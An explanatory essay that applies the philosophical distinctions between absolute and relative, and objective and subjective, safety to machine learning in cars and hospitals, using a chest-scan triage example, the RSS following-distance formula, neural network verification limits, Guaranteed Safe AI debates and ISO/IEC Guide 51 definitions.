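# Absolute and relative safety, and objective and subjective safety, in machine learning for safety-critical uses

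## What safety means and the two distinctions

In engineering, a system is safe if it causes no harm, or if its risk of causing harm is low enough for people to accept. In machine learning, a program called a model learns its behaviour from data instead of following rules that a person wrote. Carmakers and hospitals put such models to safety-critical uses, in which a failure can kill, injure or do other serious damage. For example, a model may steer a car or sort scans in an emergency department.

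In safety-critical uses, "this model is safe" can mean several things. It can mean that the model carries no risk at all (absolute safety) or that people have reduced its risk to an acceptable level (relative safety). It can also mean that the model is safe whatever anyone thinks (objective safety), or only that someone thinks it is safe (subjective or perceived safety). "Safety is More Than the Antonym of Risk", a 2006 paper by the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson, sets out both distinctions.

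### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, take this as the baseline in safety science, which studies how to keep engineered systems from hurting people. They argue that writers on AI have stretched "safety" to cover systemic injustice, threats to human existence and milder damage to mental wellbeing. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and Stoneham, 2025) reports that some governments and researchers want this wider meaning. The dispute matters less for automated driving and medicine, where the main fear is physical injury, which is harm under either definition.

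Safety also depends on severity. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) counts an unwanted outcome as a harm only if its severity passes some threshold. A wrong diagnosis is a safety issue, but a streaming service picking the wrong video compression is not, because it only annoys the viewer.

A hazard is a potential source of harm. ICAO, the UN's aviation body, defines it as a condition or object "with the potential to cause or contribute to" an aircraft incident or accident, wording that the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen reproduces. Ice on a runway is a hazard even if no aircraft lands there.

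Risk combines how likely a harm is with how bad it would be, usually by multiplying the two to get the expected harm. Suppose a fault in a car's braking software causes a crash on 1 trip in 10,000, and each crash injures two people. The expected harm is 1/10,000 × 2 = 0.0002 injuries per trip, or 200 injuries per million trips. If the maker adds a second sensor and crashes fall to 1 trip in 50,000, the expected harm drops to 40 injuries per million trips. This is the residual risk, the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Deciding whether a residual risk is tolerable requires a separate rule, called a risk acceptance criterion.

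(Multiplying also throws information away. A fault that struck on one trip in a million and injured 200 people in a pile-up would have the same expected harm as the original fault, and plenty of people would not regard the two as equally bad.)

The sum assumes known probabilities. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, contrasts a bet at the roulette table, where the odds are known, with a choice between two dinner parties, where nobody could state them. Decision theorists call the first case "risk" and the second "uncertainty". Hansson argues that almost all real decisions resemble the choice between dinner parties, and that engineers who treat them like roulette have simplified the problem.

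Machine learning researchers draw a related distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance variation, and more data does not remove it. After a million throws of a fair die, the next throw is as unpredictable as the first. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge. If the die may be loaded, a few hundred throws will greatly reduce the uncertainty about whether it is.

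Epistemic uncertainty is why the 2006 paper's title denies that safety is simply the opposite of risk. Möller (2005) had already objected in *Analysing Safety* that the usual definition "leaves out the crucial aspect of deficiencies in knowledge". Hansson gives the example of a shipbuilder who proposes an unsinkable ship. Calculations show that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars for each life they could be expected to save. Hansson says a good engineer keeps the lifeboats anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. On this view, if two systems have the same estimated risk, the one with better evidence for its estimate is safer.

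### How a model learns, and why it errs

In supervised learning, developers give a program a training set of examples labeled with the right answers, such as 100,000 chest scans that radiologists have marked "urgent" or "not urgent". The program predicts a label for each scan, compares its predictions with the radiologists' labels, and adjusts its internal numbers slightly to reduce the average error. After many rounds, it can label new scans using a rule that nobody wrote down. Developers assume that what worked on the examples will also work on new patients, but Varshney describes several ways this can fail. The new cases may differ systematically from the examples, a problem known as distribution shift. The examples may also come from the right population but include almost no cases of some rare condition, so the model's answers for that condition depend on assumptions built into its design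 rather than on evidence. Finally, even a model with an excellent long-run average is used on a finite number of patients, so a small clinic can see a much higher error rate than the average.

A model may give no warning when this happens. Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, point out that a model can report high confidence in a wrong answer about a class of object missing from its training. Developers often let a model decline to answer when its confidence is low (the "reject option"), but this does not catch errors made with high confidence.

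### The two distinctions

Absolute safety against a given harm allows no risk of that harm, while relative safety allows risk up to an acceptable level. According to Hansson's encyclopedia entry *Safety Engineering*, "safety" in everyday speech often means absolute safety, the "certainty that accidents or other harms will not occur", but engineers can achieve only relative safety, in which harm is "unlikely but not impossible". Hansson blames this ambiguity for many misunderstandings between experts and the public. For example, an engineer might call a plant safe, meaning that its risk is below the acceptable level, and the neighbours might think this means that no accident will ever happen.

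A NASA technical memorandum from January 2025 starts from a similar puzzle. People readily claim to know that complicated systems are safe, but admit that they know very little about it when an expert challenges them. The memorandum explains this with epistemic contextualism, the view that what counts as knowing something depends on the setting. People would back down in the same way if the meaning of "safe" shifted from relative to absolute.

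Relative safety depends on the acceptable level of risk, not on a comparison with something else, because one model can be safer than another and still carry more risk than anyone accepts. The acceptable level varies a good deal. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) note in *On the Safety of Machine Learning* that society tolerates hundreds of thousands of deaths a year in motor vehicles but only tens in commercial aircraft.

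An objectively safe model is safe regardless of anyone's point of view, even if everyone who uses it is afraid of it. Subjective safety depends on the point of view of a particular person, such as a passenger, a nurse or a regulator, so the same model can be subjectively safe for the nurse and not for the regulator. Möller doubts that anyone can establish objective safety in the strict sense, since every evaluation of risk is an estimate, and proposes an intersubjective notion that relies on the best knowledge available to experts. The doubt is about how well people can know the facts about a model's safety, but their beliefs about it can still be mistaken.

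Relative safety can be objective even though people choose the acceptable level of risk. Once a hospital or a regulator has fixed that level, whether the risk is below it does not depend on anyone's opinion. Similarly, people choose a speed limit, but whether a car is exceeding it does not depend on what the driver believes.

So the two distinctions are independent, and crossing them gives four combinations:

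| | Absolute | Relative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Objective** | The risk is zero | The risk is at or below the acceptable level |
| **Subjective** | Someone believes that the risk is zero | Someone believes that the risk is at or below the acceptable level |

Absolute objective safety implies relative objective safety, because zero risk is below any level a person might accept. Neither objective nor subjective safety implies the other. Belief can still affect risk by changing what people do. Hansson mentions drivers who drove faster, or braked later, once their cars had better brakes. This effect is causal, and describing it requires distinguishing the drivers' belief from the actual danger.

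### A worked example

Imagine a hospital with a model that reads chest scans and moves the urgent ones to the top of the radiologists' queue. Out of every 1,000 urgent cases it misses 2, and the hospital has decided to accept up to 5. The miss rate can stand in for risk here, provided that a missed case does about the same harm each time. (Overall accuracy could not. If 1 scan in 100 is urgent, a model that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.)

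Objectively, the model is not absolutely safe, because it misses some urgent cases and one of those patients may die waiting. It is relatively safe, because 2 is below the limit of 5. The radiologists have read the test results and believe that the model stays within the limit, so for them it is subjectively safe in the relative sense. A new doctor on the night shift, who has never seen the model miss anything, wrongly believes that it catches every urgent case, so for that doctor it is subjectively safe in the absolute sense.

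Then the hospital installs a new scanner. Its images differ in contrast from any in the training set, and the model now misses 20 urgent cases in 1,000. If the hospital sees 4,000 urgent cases a year, the model will miss 80 instead of 8, and the limit is 20. Nobody has counted the misses yet, and the staff still trust the model, so it is subjectively safe but objectively not safe enough. It was never absolutely safe, because it always carried some risk, so a check for absolute safety alone would give the same result before and after the tenfold rise in misses.

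People can also believe that a model is unsafe when it is safe. If the hospital had kept its old scanner and a newspaper had reported one of the 2 misses, the staff might well have stopped relying on a model that was within the limit.

Fearnley and Habli stress that safety depends on the context of operation. The scanner example illustrates this, because nobody altered the model itself. "The model is safe" is shorthand for a claim about a model in a particular use.

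### How the terms reached machine learning

In 2016, Varshney, at IBM, brought the philosophers' account of safety into machine learning, drawing on later work by Möller and Hansson. Safety here means the "reduction or minimization of risk and uncertainty of harmful events". Varshney objected that standard machine learning roughly addresses risk by reducing average error in training, but does not address epistemic uncertainty. This omission matters most in uses like medical diagnosis, where the stakes are high and examples are often few. It matters less for a web portal choosing its top story, which has billions of clicks to learn from and little to lose.

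Varshney and Alemzadeh then wrote that existing notions of safety in the field were mostly of the "I know it when I see it" variety. They summarised the definition of Möller and colleagues and explicitly adopted it: "We define safety in machine learning in the same way".

Under this definition, developers should reduce risk and uncertainty, but there is no point at which they may stop and call the model safe. Deciding whether the chest-scan model passes therefore also requires the concepts of relative safety and an acceptable level.

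Vonderhaar and colleagues use that vocabulary in their study of how to train a model to recognise ambulances and other emergency vehicles for self-driving cars. They cite the 2006 paper and apply its four terms to models. Absolute safety means "zero risk associated with the model", and relative safety means risk "reduced to an acceptable level". Safety is objective when "point of view does not affect the safety of the model". Subjective safety requires only that "an entity perceives a model to be safe", which they connect with trust. They conclude that safety-critical fields would focus "solely on relative safety" because nobody can eliminate risk completely in such applications.

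Their method addresses the epistemic side. They build an ontology, a structured map of the concepts in a domain and how these vary, and check whether the training images cover it, including differences in blur, lighting and resolution. This can expose a gap in the data before the car encounters it on the road. The method does not measure how often the finished detector will miss an ambulance, so a complete dataset gives a reason to expect relative safety but does not demonstrate it. Their definition of objective safety omits Möller's reservation that, strictly speaking, nobody can attain it.

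## Absolute safety: what zero risk would require of a learned model

Vonderhaar and colleagues set absolute safety aside because nobody can eliminate all risk, but some writers on aviation have defined safety in absolute terms. Miller (1988) held that "safety means no harm", and Tench (1985) held that safety is "by definition the absence of accidents".

Taken literally, these definitions describe what happens, whereas absolute safety concerns what could happen. The chest-scan model described earlier misses 2 of every 1,000 urgent cases, so in a week with 50 urgent cases it has about a 90% chance of missing none. Tench's definition would count a week with no misses as safe, although the model carried the same risk as in any other week.

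In *Safety Engineering*, Hansson thought that ordinary speakers often use "safe" to mean "without risk". Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) later found some evidence against this in *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, a study of how people use "safe", "risky" and related words in everyday language. "Safe" often appears in the comparative, and they concluded that this counts against an all-or-nothing meaning. If "safe" simply meant "without risk", there would seem to be little use for "safer".

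I­t is suggestive evidence, but people also say that one road is straighter than another, and "straight" still means "without bends". "Safer" could mean "closer to zero risk" in the same way. The study also found that people use "safe" in several senses, so probably some speakers mean zero risk some of the time and their listeners cannot always tell. (The standards bodies ISO and IEC warn against the word for much this reason.)

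### Why a learned model keeps some risk

To be absolutely safe, a learned model would have to produce no harmful output for any input it might receive. No one can guarantee this, for several reasons.

Sometimes the input does not determine the right answer. A chest X-ray of a patient with a blood clot in the lung often looks normal. Suppose 3 in every 1,000 patients with a normal-looking X-ray have such a clot, and nothing in the image distinguishes them from the rest. A model that receives only the image must treat all 1,000 alike. If it marks them "not urgent", it misses 3 patients. If it marks them "urgent", it misses nobody, but the 3 wait in a queue with 997 people who have no clot, and the delay can harm them too. A blood test or a different scan might help, but more X-rays of the same kind would not, because the uncertainty is aleatoric for anyone who has only the X-ray.

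Even where the image determines the answer, the model has to learn the rule from a finite number of examples. Suppose a disease affects 1 patient in 100,000. A random training set of 100,000 scans has a 37% chance of containing no case of it (0.99999^100,000 ≈ 0.37), which would leave the model with no evidence about that disease, as Varshney warned. With a million scans, the chance falls to about 1 in 20,000, but it is still 37% for a disease that is ten times rarer.

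Rare diseases are one example of a more general problem, which is that most possible inputs have no training example near them. There are about 10^7,398 possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels. Nearly all look like static and will never be recorded by a camera, but the images a camera might record still vastly outnumber those in any training set. The reject option is of limited help because a model may assign high confidence to an unfamiliar input, and a system driving a car at motorway speed cannot simply withhold its output.

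Conditions also change after training. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) advises developers to assume that distribution shift will happen, and notes that a system can cause it. In its example, a self-driving car covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. This suggests a failure rate below one in a million miles, but only if traffic stays as it was during the test. Once human drivers get used to automated cars, they may drive more aggressively around them.

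Developers can reduce all of these risks with better sensors, more data and closer monitoring, but they cannot show that any risk has reached zero, because a system with a failure rate above zero can still get through a long test without failing.

### Not causing an accident

Other people could still crash into a self-driving car whose model never made a mistake. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) calls an action by a car "absolutely safe" if no accident can follow it. The paper gives the example of a car in the middle of a busy motorway, surrounded by other cars. Any of them could swerve into it, and it could do nothing to rule this out. Every motorway with more than two lanes produces such positions, so a car limited to absolutely safe actions would have to stay in the parking lot.

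*Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) also holds that a single road user cannot ensure absolute safety by its own behaviour.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a driver-assistance company, therefore gave up on guaranteeing that the car will never be in an accident and proposed guaranteeing that it will never cause one. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into formulas. It starts from common-sense rules, such as not cutting in recklessly, taking care where visibility is limited, and avoiding an accident whenever that is possible without causing another.

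The simplest rule is not to hit the car in front. Suppose the front car suddenly brakes as hard as the model assumes it can. The rear car needs some time to respond, and in the worst case it is still accelerating during that time. It then brakes until it stops. The gap is safe if the rear car stops before reaching the front car, so the minimum gap is the rear car's stopping distance minus the front car's:

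$d_{\min} = v_r\,\rho + \frac{1}{2}a\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$

(or zero, if this is negative). Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, $\rho$ is the response time, $a$ is the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, $b_r$ is the least braking the rear car will then apply, and $b_f$ is the hardest braking the front car might apply.

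Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h), one behind the other, when the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s². During the response time it covers 15 + 0.25 = 15.25 m and reaches 31 m/s. Braking from that speed takes another 31²/8 ≈ 120.1 m, for a total of about 135.4 m. The front car stops in 30²/16 ≈ 56.3 m, so the rear car must stay about 79 m behind.

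The guarantee that the rear car never hits the front car follows by induction. Whenever the gap becomes too small, the rear car must respond as described and keep braking until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Each episode starts from a gap that was only just safe, and the formula ensures that the car gets through it without a collision. The next episode starts in the same way, so the guarantee holds for the whole drive. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) contains a proof of this part of RSS, which covers motion along the lane. The proof is in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions.

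But the front car may have better brakes than the formula assumes. If it can brake at 10 m/s², it stops in 45 m, and the rear car needs a gap of about 90 m. A rear car that had kept a 79 m gap would, in the worst case, hit the stopped car at about 34 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that the proof fails in such a case. They could protect it by assuming that the front car might stop instantly, but the gap would then grow to 135 m, or four and a half seconds of driving. They think traffic could not flow normally under such a rule, so they want regulators to set reasonable values instead. Setting those values means deciding which braking manoeuvres are unlikely enough for the car to ignore, which is a decision about acceptable risk.

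The proof also takes the speeds and the gap as given. In a real car, learned models help estimate these from cameras and other sensors, and a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead will not keep its distance from it. The paper's target for sensing errors is a one-in-a-billion probability of a fatality per hour of driving. So even under this scheme, the car as a whole gets a guarantee of only relative safety.

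### Proofs about the network itself

RSS is convenient to prove theorems about because people wrote its rules. A neural network, the kind of learned model that most image recognition uses, learns its rule from data, but researchers can still prove some things about it.

A common target is local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image if it gives the same label to that image and to every image that differs from it by at most a small number ε in each pixel. A proof of this, called a robustness certificate, covers all of these nearby images, including ones that nobody has tried, which testing cannot do. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) rejects the common inference that a network must be robust because an attack on it failed.

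Proving a property of a network is difficult because of the number of cases. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a toy network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). We want to prove that the sum never exceeds 1.5. A quick method bounds each unit separately. Each is at most 1, so the method can only show that the sum is at most 2, and it fails to prove the property even though the property is true. A complete method looks at positive and negative x separately. In each case one unit is zero and the other is at most 1, so the sum is at most 1, which proves the property.

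With n units there can be up to 2^n cases. Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that exact verification of such networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every instance. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that small random changes to a network's parameters do not, in general, remove the hard instances. The theorem is about worst-case networks and does not predict how long a verifier will take on an ordinary trained one.

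In practice, verifiers do well on small networks. In the robustness experiments of *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), with search limited to 45 seconds per query, about 1% of instances timed out for networks that classify handwritten digits or small photographs, and 5% for TaxiNet, a vision network for taxiing aircraft. The verifier reports these instances as "unknown". An annual competition tracks progress. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that 8 teams competed on 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2026 round again compared methods by scalability and speed.

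Giving the verifier more time may not help much. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) notes that in the 2025 results, the number of instances a leading verifier solved levelled off after five minutes. The paper's own experiments used four-layer networks, partly because these are small enough to verify. The researchers trained ten networks on each dataset with different random seeds and checked each network's robustness near 100 inputs. Certified robustness varied enormously with the seed. A certificate therefore applies only to one set of trained parameters, and a developer who retrains the model has to verify it again.

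In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, said that a model with a few billion parameters is "wildly larger" than anything verification tools can usefully handle. Hatfield-Dodds also warned against proofs that treat a computer's rounded numbers as exact real numbers, because the program itself runs on the rounded ones.

Even if the hospital had a robustness certificate for each of its 100,000 training scans, the certificates would cover only scans within ε of those. A new patient's scan would almost certainly fall outside that range, and so would a scan from the new scanner if the contrast had changed by more than ε. Robustness also means only that the label stays the same, so the model could give the same wrong label to every scan within ε.

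### Guaranteed Safe AI

Proving that a car will not hit anyone requires much more than a proof about pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues propose to do it with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable; for a self-driving car, it might include traffic rules and a ban on physically harming others. A verifier then produces a proof, or some other quantitative guarantee, that the system satisfies the specification according to the world model. They call this family of approaches Guaranteed Safe AI.

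The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of breaking the specification, although the name suggests absolute safety. Martinez Suñe, defending the proposal in an online discussion, wrote that it "does not rely on guaranteeing a 0% failure rate".

The guarantee is also limited by the accuracy of the world model. According to Dalrymple and colleagues, if the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system that provably satisfies its specification for n steps in the model will satisfy it in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and ε is one in a million. An hour has 36,000 steps, and 0.999999^36,000 ≈ 0.965, so the guarantee allows up to a 3.5% chance of a violation in every hour of driving. Lowering that limit to one in a billion would require an ε of about 3 in 100 trillion.

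Critics have focused on the world model. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024) argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that guarantees about the physical world can at most cover a rough approximation of it over a short period. Dickson's example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers verified that bugs in the code would not make its software fail, but their proof did not cover the landing itself, or even a faulty transistor in the lander's computer. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed and software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk, so about 40% of missions would still fail with flawless software. Hatfield-Dodds similarly objects that anyone who proves a system safe relative to a world model has only moved the problem to convincing everyone else that the world model is right.

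*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, argues that a world model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model can correctly predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting the temperature itself. The model must allow for everything that could really happen, but it may also allow for things that could not. This is called a "sound overapproximation". RSS, for instance, allows for any braking by the front car up to a limit, rather than predicting when it will brake. However, a limit high enough to cover every real car makes the required gaps longer.

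The co-author thinks the approach suits electrical grids and supply chains better than problems that depend on what individual people do. A commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Road traffic seems to fall between the two. Physics limits how hard a car can brake, but if the model allowed for everything a pedestrian beside a busy road might do next, traffic would have to stop.

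The co-author also wants a monitor that compares the world model's predictions with incoming data and switches to a more cautious backup system when they diverge. Another commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* liked the idea but called it "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". That would be right about an unconditional guarantee. With a conditional one, like the guarantee in RSS, it makes sense to check whether the condition still holds. (The check may come too late, though. A monitor can detect that the car ahead is braking at 10 m/s² only once it is doing so.)

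Advances in AI have weakened only one of the two objections in this debate, that formal proofs take too much human work. AI systems now write very long computer-checked proofs, so this objection matters far less than it did. It still applies in part to neural networks, because in the worst case the number of cases to check grows exponentially, no matter who or what does the proving.

Proof checking does not answer the objection that the formal model may not match the world. A proof checker can confirm that a gap of 79 m is enough if the front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but someone has to measure real cars to find out whether they brake harder than that. Dickson made much the same distinction, accepting that AI would help with proofs but seeing far less evidence that it would help with modelling and specification. The co-author is more hopeful, and expects AI assistants to draft models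 and find counterexamples while human experts check the results. This could make modelling much faster and catch many mistakes, but people would still need observations to tell whether a model is true.

For the hospital, the specification may be the bigger problem. Nobody can define an urgent chest scan in terms of pixels, which is a large part of why the hospital uses a learned model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that a specification could use neural networks to represent concepts that are hard to define. But if a second network defines "urgent", a proof that the first always agrees with it guarantees correct results only where the second is correct, and the second is also a learned model with the same kinds of residual risk.

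Proofs work much better where a complete specification exists. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described an automated method that turned a trained network into Python code, which the researchers then proved would add any numbers correctly, including numbers outside the training data. That proof was possible because addition has an exact definition of the right answer, and no such definition exists for which chest scans are urgent.

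### Zero as a goal

People can still aim for zero without claiming to have reached it. In 1997 the Swedish parliament adopted Vision Zero, a road safety policy whose long-term goal is no deaths or serious injuries in traffic. *Philosophical Considerations on Vision Zero* (Bany, 2013) describes its ethical basis as the principle that deaths and serious injuries are never acceptable in exchange for mobility. Because drivers will keep making mistakes, the policy makes designers of roads and cars responsible for ensuring that those mistakes do not kill anyone, and for learning from every serious crash so that it does not happen again.

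People can support Vision Zero while accepting that Swedish roads carry risk. In 2019, 223 people died on them, and the interim target was to reduce annual deaths to 220 by 2020.

Some critics think it is irrational to pursue a goal that nobody can reach. Edvardsson Björnberg, Hansson and colleagues (2023) review their arguments in *The Vision Zero Handbook*. Goals are supposed to guide and motivate people, and people who realise they cannot reach a goal may stop trying. Long (2012), writing about workplace safety, argued that absolute goals prime workers for failure and make them cynical. Morgan (2018) claimed that 25% to 30% of fatal and serious crashes would remain even if automatic braking became widespread, although the handbook notes that Morgan cited no publication with the details.

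The handbook's main reply is that a goal need only be approachable. Political movements have fought for equality and freedom without expecting to achieve them completely, and have still made progress. This seems enough to answer the charge of irrationality. The psychological evidence on whether unreachable goals discourage people is mixed. Harder goals generally make people try harder, but only until the goal seems hopeless. The handbook argues that Vision Zero has not reached that point, because countries that adopted it have succeeded in reducing deaths.

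Cost is a harder objection. Elvik (1999) argued that eliminating traffic deaths could use up so much money that more people would die of other causes. Edvardsson Björnberg and colleagues reply that Elvik relied on a very uncertain link between national income and mortality. Their criticism of the calculation is fair, but money spent on one safety measure still can't be spent on another. Elsewhere in the handbook, Hansson recommends using cost-effectiveness analysis to find the measures that bring the largest improvements, so that people at least know where to start.

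However, Hansson does not think zero risk works as a condition for approval. He objects to proposals to ban any chemical unless its maker can prove it harmless, because he thinks nobody could ever provide such a proof. For instance, a substance that raised people's lifetime risk of a fatal heart attack from 10% to 11% would kill one in a hundred of those exposed, but even a large, well-run study would probably not detect the increase.

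The hospital can likewise aim for no missed cases with the chest-scan model and investigate every miss as a failure, but it would never use a model if it first demanded proof of zero risk.

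## How standards bodies define relative safety

When engineers call a braking system or an X-ray machine safe, they often use a definition written by a standards committee. Many of these definitions are based on Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who draft other standards. Guide 51 defines safety in relative terms, so a product is safe if its risk is tolerable.

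### Three editions of Guide 51

ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (first edition, 1990) defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". Its introduction adds that "there can be no absolute safety" and that any product "can only be relatively safe". It describes estimating the probability and severity of a harm as "an empirical scientific activity", and says that judging whether the risk is acceptable depends on the society concerned.

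The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (1999), shortened the definition to "freedom from unacceptable risk". This changed little, because risk already meant risk of harm. The edition kept the sentence about absolute safety and described tolerable risk as a balance between that ideal and other considerations, such as benefit to the user and cost.

The third, ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), defines safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". It treats "tolerable" and "acceptable" as synonyms, so the meaning is again much the same. It replaces the flat denial of absolute safety with the statement that all products include hazards and therefore carry some residual risk. It also changes "physical injury" to "injury" in the definition of harm. This might admit some of the psychological harm that Fearnley and Habli want to exclude, although the definition already covered damage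 to health.

The 2014 edition, which ISO/IEC confirmed in July 2025, is still current. IEC has since published a supplement for machines that work with people, *Guidelines for safety-related risk assessment and risk reduction for collaborative safety system* (2026).

### Reducing a risk until it is tolerable

Clause 6 of Guide 51 describes an iterative process for reducing a risk to a tolerable level. For example, an early version of the hospital's chest-scan model might miss 9 urgent cases in 1,000, when the hospital accepts at most 5.

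The developers first identify who will use the model and whom else it affects, including especially vulnerable people. They write down the intended use, which is to order the radiologists' queue, and any reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a tired doctor assuming that an unflagged scan is healthy. Next they list the hazards at every stage, from installation through operation and repair to disposal. They estimate the risk from each hazard and compare it with the tolerable level. Here the risk is 9 and the tolerable level is 5, so they have to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment.

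ISO/IEC ranks the ways of reducing risk. Changes to the design come first, then guards and protective devices, and then information for users, because guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. For the chest-scan model, a design change might be to lower the score at which it flags a scan. A guard might be a rule that a radiologist reads every scan within four hours, whether or not the model flags it, and information for users might be a warning in the manual.

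The developers must also check that a fix has not created another intolerable risk. A lower cutoff score catches more urgent cases but also flags more non-urgent patients, so the urgent ones may wait longer for a radiologist. If the misses fall to 2 in 1,000 and the wait is still short enough, the developers can stop, whereas Varshney's definition gave them no stopping point.

### "The current values of society"

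Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept in a given context "based on the current values of society". A model can therefore stop being safe without changing. If better models became common and the hospital cut its limit from 5 misses to 1, the model that misses 2 would no longer be safe, although it would harm no more patients than before. Guide 51 advises reviewing the tolerable level when new technology or knowledge makes improvements affordable.

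Michael Holloway, a NASA engineer writing in a personal capacity, gave commercial air travel as a real example in a mailing-list message that Rae (2014) quotes in *words you cannot use at GM*. The public regarded flying as safe decades ago, when the accident rate was much higher than it is now. Holloway thinks the public would no longer call it safe if the old rate returned.

The level can also vary within one country at one time. Peter Sheppard, a rail safety engineer, wrote in the same discussion that Britain's railways had agreed on different meanings of "acceptably safe" for workers and passengers.

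### "Recognized hazards"

The public often takes "safe" to mean protected from all hazards, which ISO/IEC calls "a misunderstanding" in Clause 4. ISO/IEC says the word means protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm". It advises against using "safe" and "safety" as adjectives where they add no information, since readers may take them as a promise of no risk. It prefers "protective helmet" to "safety helmet", and "slip resistant floor-covering" to "safe floor-covering". By the same advice, a developer would replace "safe model" with something like "model that misses at most 5 urgent cases in 1,000", which is clumsier but gives the hospital much more information.

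(It is a little high-handed to call the public's usage a misunderstanding, since ISO and IEC do not own the word.)

The word "recognized" matters a great deal for machine learning. Suppose nobody had recognized that a new scanner could make the chest-scan model less accurate. Under clause 4, the hospital could still call the model safe while it missed 20 urgent cases in 1,000, because the model was protected from every recognized hazard. Under the guide's formal definition, the model would not be safe, because its risk was above the tolerable level whether or not anyone knew.

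The two passages conflict. One way to reconcile them is to read the formal definition as defining what safety is, and clause 4 as describing what a manufacturer can reasonably promise. With a learned model, the two can differ greatly, because the model's failures often come from features of the data that nobody thought to list.

The phrase "likely to cause harm" creates a similar mismatch. A braking fault that occurs on one trip in a million and injures 200 people is unlikely to cause harm on any given trip, but its risk may still be intolerable.

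### Cars, medical devices and aircraft

Committees for particular industries mostly keep the relative definition. They change the adjective, or limit the definition to certain causes of harm:

| Source | Covers | Meaning of safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEC 61508 | Electronic systems with a safety function | Freedom from unacceptable risk |
| ISO 26262 | Faults in the electronics of road vehicles | Absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions |
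| ISO 21448 | Road vehicles in which nothing has broken | Absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Absence of unreasonable risk from AI errors |
| ISO 14971 | Medical devices | Freedom from unacceptable risk |
| ICAO | Aviation | Risks reduced and controlled to an acceptable level |

IEC 61508 deals with "functional safety", the part of safety that depends on an electronic system working correctly, such as by closing a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The *safety* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines safety only in terms of risk "to the outside", so damage that a system does only to itself would not count.

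The car industry calls a risk "unreasonable" where Guide 51 calls it "not tolerable". Like Guide 51, ISO 26262 refers to society's moral concepts to explain which risks these are. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable, but a learned model can do harm when nothing has malfunctioned. *此安全非彼安全* (Zhao, 2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, gives the example of a vehicle perception system that has no random hardware fault but is dangerous because its performance is limited. ISO 21448 covers such cases.

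For the ambulance detector that Vonderhaar and colleagues studied, ISO 26262 covers a memory fault that stops it from working. ISO 21448 covers errors that occur when every part works but the training images included too few ambulances at night. Many of the errors described earlier are of this second kind, so ISO 21448 probably matters more for learned components.

ISO/IEC's *Guide to the development and inclusion of aspects of safety* (2019) adapts Guide 51 for medical devices. Its definition of "safe" requires that "risks from recognized hazardous situations have been reduced to an acceptable level". The definition therefore allows some risk to remain and leaves out dangers nobody has recognised. The guide also calls for "safe" to appear only together with "effective", meaning that the device does what it is for. A chest-scan model that flagged every scan as urgent would miss no urgent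 case, but it would not be effective, because it could not help decide which scans to read first.

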